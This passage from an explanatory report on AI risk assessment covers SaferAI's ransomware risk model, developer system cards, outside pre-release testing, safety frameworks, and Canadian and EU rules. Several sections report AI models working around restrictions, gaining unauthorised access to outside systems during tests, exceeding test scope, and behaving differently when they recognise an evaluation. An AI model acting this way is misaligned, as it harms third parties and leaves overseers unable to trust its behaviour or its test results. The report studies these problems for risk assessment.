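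The same problem affects limits on acceptable risk. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, mentions a 10% rise in cybercrime as one possible threshold. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even if AI multiplied the $102 million scenario by ten, it would add less than 1% to a total of $100 billion. A tenfold increase would therefore seriously harm the firms concerned but remain far below the threshold. Murray and colleagues suggest translating an overall limit into a limit for each scenario, but someone would again have to estimate the scenario's share.

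Narrow scenarios are better for comparing defences. A firm that knows which of the nine steps AI makes easiest can decide, without knowing the global total, whether to spend money on patching software or protecting backups.

### An AI described by its test scores

SaferAI reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers tied each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant.

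Some of the benchmarks are a poor match for the attack steps. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so SaferAI used Cybench scores to estimate whether a victim would pay. It reasoned that Cybench's cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an AI could encrypt the victim's files. Several experts found it hard to generalise from the puzzles to the payment step. They pointed out that AI developers now train heavily on technical problems, so a model that is excellent at coding may be no better than an older one at persuasion.

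The method also assumes that an AI which can solve one task can solve every easier one. SaferAI's best BountyBench result came from OpenAI's o3 model, which found five of the flaws. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. SaferAI then counted up from task 1 for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within 113. It stopped at task 14, where the sum is 105, and so treated o3 as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. But o3 had actually solved three much harder tasks and failed most of the easy ones. Experts who imagined an AI that could reliably solve the first 14 tasks were therefore estimating the effects of a rather different model.

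The "late-2025 AI" in the table also combines results from two models. Its BountyBench level comes from o3 and its Cybench level from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the BountyBench leaderboard did not yet include newer models. Murray and colleagues think this probably made them underestimate what AI could do at the time.

The risk model doesn't account for how the AI is deployed. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they get past its safeguards or because they have modified a freely available model. The estimate is therefore the same for a closely monitored service and a free download. Murray and colleagues say they could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left this out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models. This is reasonable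 as a worst case, but it means a developer can't use the risk model as it stands to work out how much a new safeguard would reduce the risk.

### Attackers and defenders who react

SaferAI estimated the number of attackers separately from their chance of success, but better odds would probably attract more attackers. If high values tend to occur together, the errors cancel less often. In the invented example with four factors, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of logarithms would raise the total uncertainty from a factor of 9 to a factor of about 32. SaferAI's simulation partly reduces this problem by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert, so a generally pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. But it doesn't capture the links that a single expert would expect between the factors.

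The models also assume that defences stay fixed. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which may well be true of small firms. Over several years, though, firms that lose money to ransomware will tend to improve their security, and some will use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do. Ignoring these improvements biases the estimates upward, although other omissions bias them downward. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they may give too little weight to a rare attack that costs billions, and the nine scenarios include no entirely new kind of attack.

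In one experiment, SaferAI researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but the experiment had only one reviewer, and an expert can spot an implausible number without knowing the right one.

A comparison with real incidents would be much better evidence. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent annual records show no rise, its builders should revisit their assumptions. In its forum post, SaferAI says it has not yet compared its models with incident data but plans to. The comparison will be difficult because firms often hide attacks, gangs rarely publicise their failures, and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. At first,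 it may only be possible to check the baseline, but that would still be worthwhile because so much of the uncertainty is there.

### Asking experts for the total directly

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien argued that experts would do better to estimate total annual damage directly. They could then use everything they know about a particular AI, rather than a benchmark score, and account for how criminals and defenders react to each other. Fabien also objected to SaferAI's point that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every part but would disagree about the total, then they disagree about how the parts combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

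SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may each imagine a different scenario. It cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that the benefit might be lost when the parts are recombined. It also conceded that letting experts imagine different scenarios might help, because their average would then cover more possibilities, but it had not tested this.

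GovAI has tried the direct approach for worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, respondents estimated total annual damage if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, meaning top-quality tools for breaking into systems. Their median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This kind of estimate is more useful for release decisions because it covers worms as a whole. But the sample was small, and developers and defenders can't tell from the total alone which step to work on. Direct estimates can also be inconsistent with each other, as the biology survey showed.

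Fabien's objection is strongest against the total estimate, especially for an AI that people can already study in detail. The case for breaking the estimate into parts is that it shows where the risk comes from and gives critics something specific to correct. SaferAI compares its models to the Reactor Safety Study in this respect. But the extra detail doesn't make the AI or its deployment better defined.

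SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed models, but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. It could do a cheap version by asking each expert for a total before showing them the breakdown. If an expert's total was ten times the product of their answers, SaferAI could ask them what the formula had left out.

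## Released AI models: developers' reports and changing deployments

A developer about to release a model can test the model itself but can't be sure who will use it, which tools they will connect to it or how much computing time they will buy. Developers publish much of what they find in a "system card", a report released with the model.

### Three kinds of capability assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI companies. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the methods those companies use.

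A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, it probably adds little biological risk. The comparison also works for a model of similar ability if the developer will protect it with similar safeguards. This method needs little information about attackers, but it can miss gradual increases in capability. If each release scores 10% better than the last and none gets a closer look, scores will more than double after eight releases. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large an improvement, or how much elapsed time, will trigger a fuller assessment.

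A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply a skill that experts believe would-be attackers now lack and need to cause serious harm. If novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can provide those skills. The result is only as reliable as the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails a test of its ability to invent new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

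In a threat simulation assessment, people carry out a large part of an attack in harmless form, some with the model and some without it. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices was close to this. The organisers must define much more than they would for a benchmark, including the participants, tools, tasks and time allowed, but they can measure uplift directly.

The Forum suggests that a comparison is usually enough for weaker models. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer looks for remaining bottlenecks and, if it finds none, simulates the attack. An assessor has to specify more of the threat and the deployment for stronger models.

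### Two release reports from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol eight days later, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both.

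Outside groups tested the models before release. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, studied Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers Astra's biological capabilities and safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises Anthropic's system card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarises OpenAI's ratings.

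| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | METR: an early snapshot, with observations dated 23 September, 47 days before release | SecureBio: several variants of one saved version, tested from 26 October, 22 days before release |
| Tools and budget | METR: remote access to the model, plus information from Anthropic. Biology exercise: 16 hours per task | SecureBio: biology benchmarks, with safeguards switched on and off |
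| Deployment | General access with strong safeguards (Fable); vetted access with looser ones (Mythos) | General release with full safeguards; use inside OpenAI |
| Main threats | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, automated AI research, misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement |
| Stated conclusion | Misalignment risk "low"; second biological threshold not reached; full automation of AI research "unlikely" | "High" for biology and chemistry, "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for self-improvement |

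Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two levels.

In the bottom row, "Unlikely" is a rough probability, while "High" and "Critical" are categories of capability. The label "High" is the same whether the developer is very sure or rather unsure that the model belongs in that category.

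Testing an early snapshot saves time, but the final model may differ from it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a model identical or very similar to the released one. Some developers are trying to use automatic measurements to confirm that later changes stay within set limits, but the Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far.

METR refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment's main estimate was that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should therefore have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for automated research. This disagreement is partly about deployment, because the speed-up depends on both the model's abilities and how Anthropic's staff organise their work around it.

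#### Tests that no longer set an upper limit

METR's earlier reports show how hard it has become to measure a finished model. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It supplemented these with its own tests during ten business days of access.

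This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it makes the outside assessment less independent. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 has a similar limit. Teams with access to the model worked on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The participants had about two working days, so the model apparently made them more than seven times as fast. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

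These figures are people's judgements of how long the work would have taken, and the Active Site forecasts showed how badly experts can misjudge what AI adds. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asks what score would have counted as reaching it. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers also agreed with Anthropic about the previous version, but thought this level of testing would probably be too shallow for stronger models.

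Some of OpenAI's biology tests are carefully designed but small. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. But with only 21 results, a model that predicted 15 correctly could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere from 50% to 86%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

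#### Confidence in words

Anthropic often states its confidence in words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company considers whether its models have severe misalignment that it has not noticed and that affects their behaviour in general. It concludes that this is "very unlikely", from four lines of evidence:

- its experience with earlier models (unlikely);
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial (somewhat unlikely);
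- the training processes it actually used (somewhat unlikely);
- its tests of the models' behaviour (unlikely).

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four, which is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose that a reader starts from even odds. Let each "unlikely" cut the odds to a quarter and each "somewhat unlikely" to a half. The combined odds are then:

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64

That is a probability of about 1.5%. But if a well-hidden fault would escape all four checks for the same reason, the four together provide little more evidence than one, and the probability is nearer 20%. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone how much overlap Anthropic allowed for.

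One possible common cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal state. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

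Suppose testers see bad behaviour in 1% of all audits, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. All the bad behaviour then comes from the other 57% of audits, where the rate is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. That correction is modest, but it would be much larger if the model also recognised tests in ways that the tools missed.

### The same model with other safeguards, budgets and tools

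SecureBio's test of Astra shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help in evading the screening of orders for genetic material. The model itself could refuse, and separate programs called classifiers could block a dangerous exchange. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

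An ordinary user would have noticed no difference between the early variant and the updated one, because the classifiers blocked dangerous requests whether or not the model would have refused them. The difference matters if someone gets past the classifiers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifiers miss 1 dangerous request in 100 and the model on its own refuses 99 in 100. If the two layers fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets an answer. If the model hardly ever refuses, about 1 in 100 does. Testers who tried only the complete product would have needed a very large number of requests to detect this hundredfold difference.

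The amount of computing a model uses also affects its results. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, with one attempt at each. The same model solved 80.2% when it made several attempts in parallel and a scoring model chose among them, so the extra computing removed more than a quarter of its failures.

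Cyber attacks seem to benefit even more. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack simulated networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to capture. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required more money but no extra skill from the operator. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens could therefore have missed more than a third of what the same model did with 100 million.

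Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, so 100 million tokens cost between $800 and $4,000. In SaferAI's scheme, amateur attackers have up to $1,000 and the next group has about $10,000. Anthropic lowered the price with this release, and a price cut can let poorer attackers afford a capability even if the model itself doesn't change.

Repeated attempts partly explain why budgets matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

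P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that breaks into a network in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Retrying helps an attacker who can tell at once whether an attempt worked, as someone breaking into a computer usually can. It helps much less in biology, where each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

The evidence on tools is less exact. In the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant practical problems with the products and tools around the model, not necessarily with the model itself. Better software might therefore have improved their results without further training of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model will perform differently on the same bottleneck test with internet access than without it, and that a model that fails with today's tools may pass with later ones. Attackers can also combine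 two models, such as one that is good at ideas and one that is good at carrying them out, while assessors usually test each model alone.

Each score may be exactly right for its own set-up but wrong when applied to a deployment with different tools, budgets or safeguards. The error can make the score too high or too low. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend, as is common in the industry, on large computing budgets or on configurations that the public can't use. Such scores may overstate what a typical customer can do but be a fair guide to what a state can do.

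The simplest remedy is to publish the budget with the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does this for a test of computer use, where the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Scores at three or four budgets would be more useful, because readers could see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested. The Forum also suggests treating results as valid for only a limited time, since people find better ways to use a model after its release, often quickly. A major change of tools could likewise lower an old assessment's definition class.

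### Unintended actions during tests and internal use

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

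A restriction in a description of a deployment may be a barrier that the model can't pass, or only an instruction or obstacle that people expect it not to bypass. An assessor who mistakes the second kind for the first will underestimate the risk.

Two reports on other incidents that autumn show more precisely how assumptions about a test can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Both the testers and the models relied on this false assumption about the models' surroundings.

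Anthropic also had trouble working out which tests had been online. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed another set of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail, and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic had to reconstruct the deployment of past tests, which an assessor normally treats as known.

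In one AISI test, the environment was set up as the testers intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The setup relied on the assumption that the model would keep to its task when nothing forced it to, and that assumption failed.

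Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the long-run rate for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 47,000. The two figures cover different models, tasks and kinds of harm, so their ratio means little. But they show why it would be misleading to quote a single rate of unsanctioned actions as a fixed property of Claude.

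OpenAI has built a test for similar behaviour, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra also ran without those safeguards. Even after n runs without a failure, though, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 100 runs that is 3%, which is a lot for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day.

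The incidents also suggest that the risk can start before the release date. In a cybersecurity test, a strong model gets powerful tools and often runs without its safeguards, so the test is itself a deployment, and in some ways a more dangerous one than the public product. OpenAI's system card has a section on internal deployment, and Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use.

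AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, since customers connect their agents to the internet. A model that behaves well without internet access may still overstep its limits when connected.

### The operating-domain argument

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made a more basic objection to assessing general-purpose models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf borrowed the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means the conditions a vehicle is designed for. A car might be designed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in dry weather. Engineers can list what could go wrong under those conditions, test the car's response, and make it hand back control when it starts to rain.

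Khlaaf argues that AI needs the same treatment. Harm comes from a system acting in particular surroundings, so engineers can't identify the hazards until they know the surroundings. The developer of a general-purpose model has not defined those surroundings, so it has no basis for claiming that the model is safe overall. Test scores do not provide that basis, since they measure the model's abilities and not the hazards of its use. On this view, people should assess each application separately.

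If a bank uses the coding agent to review the bank's software on a closed network, an assessor can list the main hazards: the agent might miss a flaw, add one, delete something important or expose customer data. When a ransomware gang uses the same model, none of these is the main hazard, and no test of the model alone covers both cases.

A developer can assess a general-purpose model for specified uses. Anthropic does something like this when it releases one model as both Fable and Mythos. The use of Mythos by vetted biologists for medical research is fairly close to an operating domain, but the release of Fable to everyone, with safeguards in two fields, is not. Assessing the most common uses one by one would cover most of a model's work but perhaps not most of its risk, because criminals won't disclose how they plan to use it.

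Another reply is to assess the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations", in which testers act as attackers and remove the model's restrictions or train it further if those attackers could plausibly do so. If the model still can't overcome a bottleneck, the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model. The assessor doesn't need to know who the users are, because the risk in any real deployment should be no higher than in the worst one.

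This is a good answer for weak models but less useful for the leading ones, which have passed some of the limits. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Assuming the worst case for such a model shows only that it could be very dangerous without protection. The argument for releasing it then depends on safeguards, monitoring and vetting, which are specific to each deployment, so the assessor still needs something close to Khlaaf's operating domain.

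The worst case also changes, because it includes the best tools and largest budget an attacker could have, and both grow after the test. It covers only the harms that someone thought to test. Anthropic's August report lists "threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the claims its conclusion depends on, which usefully makes that assumption explicit.

Khlaaf's argument therefore convincingly counters any claim that a general-purpose model is simply "safe", but it is too strong if it means that nobody can learn anything about risk before the uses are known. A developer can sometimes show that a model is too weak to matter for a particular threat, and SecureBio found a weakness in Astra's safeguards in time for OpenAI to fix it before release.

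### Twelve safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework should state, before a model is tested, which results would matter and what the company would do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review that gave one company 25% for quantifying its thresholds, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in safety-critical industries and fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

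The total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, still well short of the reviewers' standard. The scores cover written policies, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The standard is also demanding, because older industries developed their methods over decades and through many accidents.

The reviewers found three gaps in nearly every framework. Companies did not give a number for how much risk they would accept, did not say which capabilities would make them pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks. The lack of a risk limit is a problem even for a very well-defined assessment. If a developer knew the exact model, its users and the likely attackers, and estimated a 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe, it would still have to decide whether 0.2% was too much. Without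 a limit set in advance, the people who want to release the model can choose one after seeing the estimate.

Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2 illustrates the same problem. When scores rise with each release and nobody has published the score that would count as too high, an outsider can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. Frameworks also change between releases. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons. Such updates may be justified, but two findings of "below the threshold" are comparable only if the threshold hasn't changed. Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to revise their frameworks, though governments have begun to require updates by law.

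## Government rules: when an assessment is required and when it must be redone

Canada requires federal departments to assess an automated system before they use it on the public, and the European Union requires developers to assess their most advanced AI models before release. Proposals in the United States would also cover training and further development, but none was law in early December 2026. Neither Canada nor the EU uses definition classes, but both sets of rules depend on how much of the system exists when someone has to make the decision.

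### Canada's two rounds of assessment

Canada's rules come from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers software that makes or helps make official decisions, such as whether someone may enter the country or receive a benefit. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, and to rule-based programs as well as AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

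Before launch, a department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Under the current instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum determines the impact level, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (above 75%). These levels are risk tiers because each has its own required safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for risk-reducing measures has its risk score reduced by 15%. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If it earned at least 62 points for risk-reducing measures, its score would drop to 45%, which is Level II.

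The department first answers the questions at the start of the design phase, when many answers can only describe intentions. The result shows which safeguards and consultations it should plan for. The department answers the questions again before production, when the system starts being used on real cases, to check that the results "accurately reflect the system that was built", and publishes this second version as the final one. If a department planned to use only applicants' ages and incomes but its developers later added medical records, the second round of answers should show the change. This round checks whether the description of the system is still accurate, but it doesn't test whether the predictions of harm were correct.

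The Government of Canada questionnaire also has a compulsory field for the project phase, either design or implementation. This field is the closest any of these rules comes to grading how fully a system is defined, but it is crude, since a project in the design phase could be a one-page idea or a nearly finished system.

Departments will not know all the answers in the first round. The instructions are to "select the lowest score option" for any question they can't answer. On the risk questions, this makes a less defined system appear less risky. Suppose a project scores 80 points, or 47%, at the design stage, and the unanswered questions later add 20 points. Its final score is 59%, so it moves from Level II to Level III.

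The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, allows a Level II system to decide cases without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. A department could therefore finish a fully automatic system and only then discover that it is Level III and needs staff to decide every case.

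The same instruction is cautious for the questions about precautions, where the lowest score withholds credit. But that credit is worth at most 15% of the risk score, so withholding it may not make up for the missing risks. This creates a bias like the one RAND found in poorly defined cost estimates, though in the Canadian questionnaire the bias is deliberate, perhaps to keep the form simple. As with PRA for AI, the reader sees a single score and can't tell how much of it comes from missing information.

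Outside experts review systems at Level II and above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends that reviewers start early enough for the department to fix problems, but late enough to compare the paperwork with "the actual system". They begin by checking the assessment answers against the evidence. If they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with the errors. This review guards well against a wrong final score, but it comes too late to prevent an expensive redesign.

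#### Changes after launch

Departments must also review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The 2023 text of the directive did not mention approval. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed adding it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, work in fast-changing conditions or have a high impact level.

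The scope guide's examples of significant changes are better analytical abilities, a different group of clients and a different service. Changes that do not count as significant include security patches, routine maintenance, a simple move to another host and retraining that barely affects how the system works. A department may therefore need a new assessment if it starts using the same software on different people.

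The directive exempts systems that departments use only for research and testing, such as a prototype running on sample data. A pilot that affects some real clients counts as production. The exemption is reasonable as long as the test is isolated, unlike Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

The Canadian rules do not specify how fully a system must be defined at the design stage, but they imply a high level of definition before production. Departments can meet that standard because they know which decision they are automating, for which clients and with which staff. These details are close to the operating domain that Khlaaf wants defined for every AI system.

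### The EU's full assessment before release

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

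According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could begin to demand information or recall models. On that timetable, they had been enforceable for four months by December 2026.

The European Commission says that the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting put the number at about 5 to 15. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the chairs warned that this threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Training compute is a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training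 starts, when it knows little else about the model.

A developer that follows the Code must do a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". It has four steps:

1. Identify the risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk with tests, scenarios and an estimate of its probability and severity.
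3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The Code allows the estimate to be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate", so it does not require an accuracy range.

#### Lighter checks during development

Between full assessments, developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full testing. Each developer chooses its own trigger points for these evaluations, based for instance on elapsed time, training compute or who has access. A developer might test a model each time training compute doubles, and again before connecting it to the internet. If the results are worrying, the developer broadens the assessment or does a full one.

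The Code also says that developers should continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But it requires the full assessment only before release and when certain later events occur, so developers may decide whether to continue training using the lighter checks, which can provide much less evidence than they would have for a decision about release. Lighter checks seem sensible while the model is still changing, because a detailed report on a half-trained model would soon be out of date.

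For models that don't exist yet, the Code requires only a forecast. A developer must estimate when it will first have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates. That range may need to be wide, since the virology forecasts were typically off by at least five years.

#### How much the developer must specify

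The Code treats the three parts of the definition differently. Nobody can run the full set of tests until the model exists, which implies a high level of definition. However, "model" in the Code usually means a group of versions, including the most advanced ones, widely used ones and ones with few or no safeguards. The developer must describe the versions it releases and how their risks differ.

The developer must describe the expected uses of the deployed model and provide "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions" about those uses, but it doesn't have to know who every user will be. The assessment should also account for foreseeable software around the model and the computing power available when people use it, which addresses some of the problems of testing a model on a small budget.

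The threat model is the part most open to interpretation. Samwald and colleagues ask for "appropriate" scenarios, with an "appropriate" number and level of detail. SaferAI's nine-step ransomware attack would surely be detailed enough, but a developer could argue that a single paragraph about cyber attacks is also appropriate, and the regulator would have to decide whether to accept it.

### Similar models and safety margins

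Developers can save some work if a new model resembles one they have already assessed. The Code calls it a "similarly safe or safer model" if it meets three conditions compared with the older "reference" model:

- the developer foresees no materially different route to harm;
- its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk;
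- no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer is exempt from some duties. For example, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release for the risk in question. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report.

Comparing a new model with a reference model is like estimating the cost of a near-copy of an existing chemical plant. The cost estimate requires good records of the older plant, but the Code is less strict about what is known of the reference model. A reference model must normally have been through the full process, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A comparison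 with such a model may be accurate even if the model's original assessment was limited.

As with other relative assessments, small increases could add up, because a new model that has completed the full process can serve as the reference for the next one. A developer could avoid this by also comparing each new model with the oldest reference in the series.

The Code requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code most clearly links a lack of definition to extra caution in its rule for comparisons with a reference model, which calls for a "sufficiently wide" margin when information about that model is missing.

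Samwald and colleagues don't say how wide a margin should be, but a developer might work one out from test results. In the UK AI Security Institute's network attacks, a tenfold larger budget improved results by up to 59%. If a developer tests only at the smaller budget and considers a 50% success rate at the larger one unacceptable, it should act when the measured rate reaches about 31%, since 31% × 1.59 is roughly 50%. It would also need allowances for better tools and for safeguards that fail.

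Benjamin and colleagues, by contrast, published specific ratios for new spacecraft. Such numbers would be hard to justify for AI now, but without them, two developers with equally uncertain assessments can choose very different margins and both call them appropriate.

### When a developer must update its report

The developer sends its assessment to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, which must justify the release and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives examples, and the table shows which parts of the system's definition each one affects.

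| Reason for an update | What has changed |
|---|---|
| More training, extra tools or more computing power per task | The model or its deployment |
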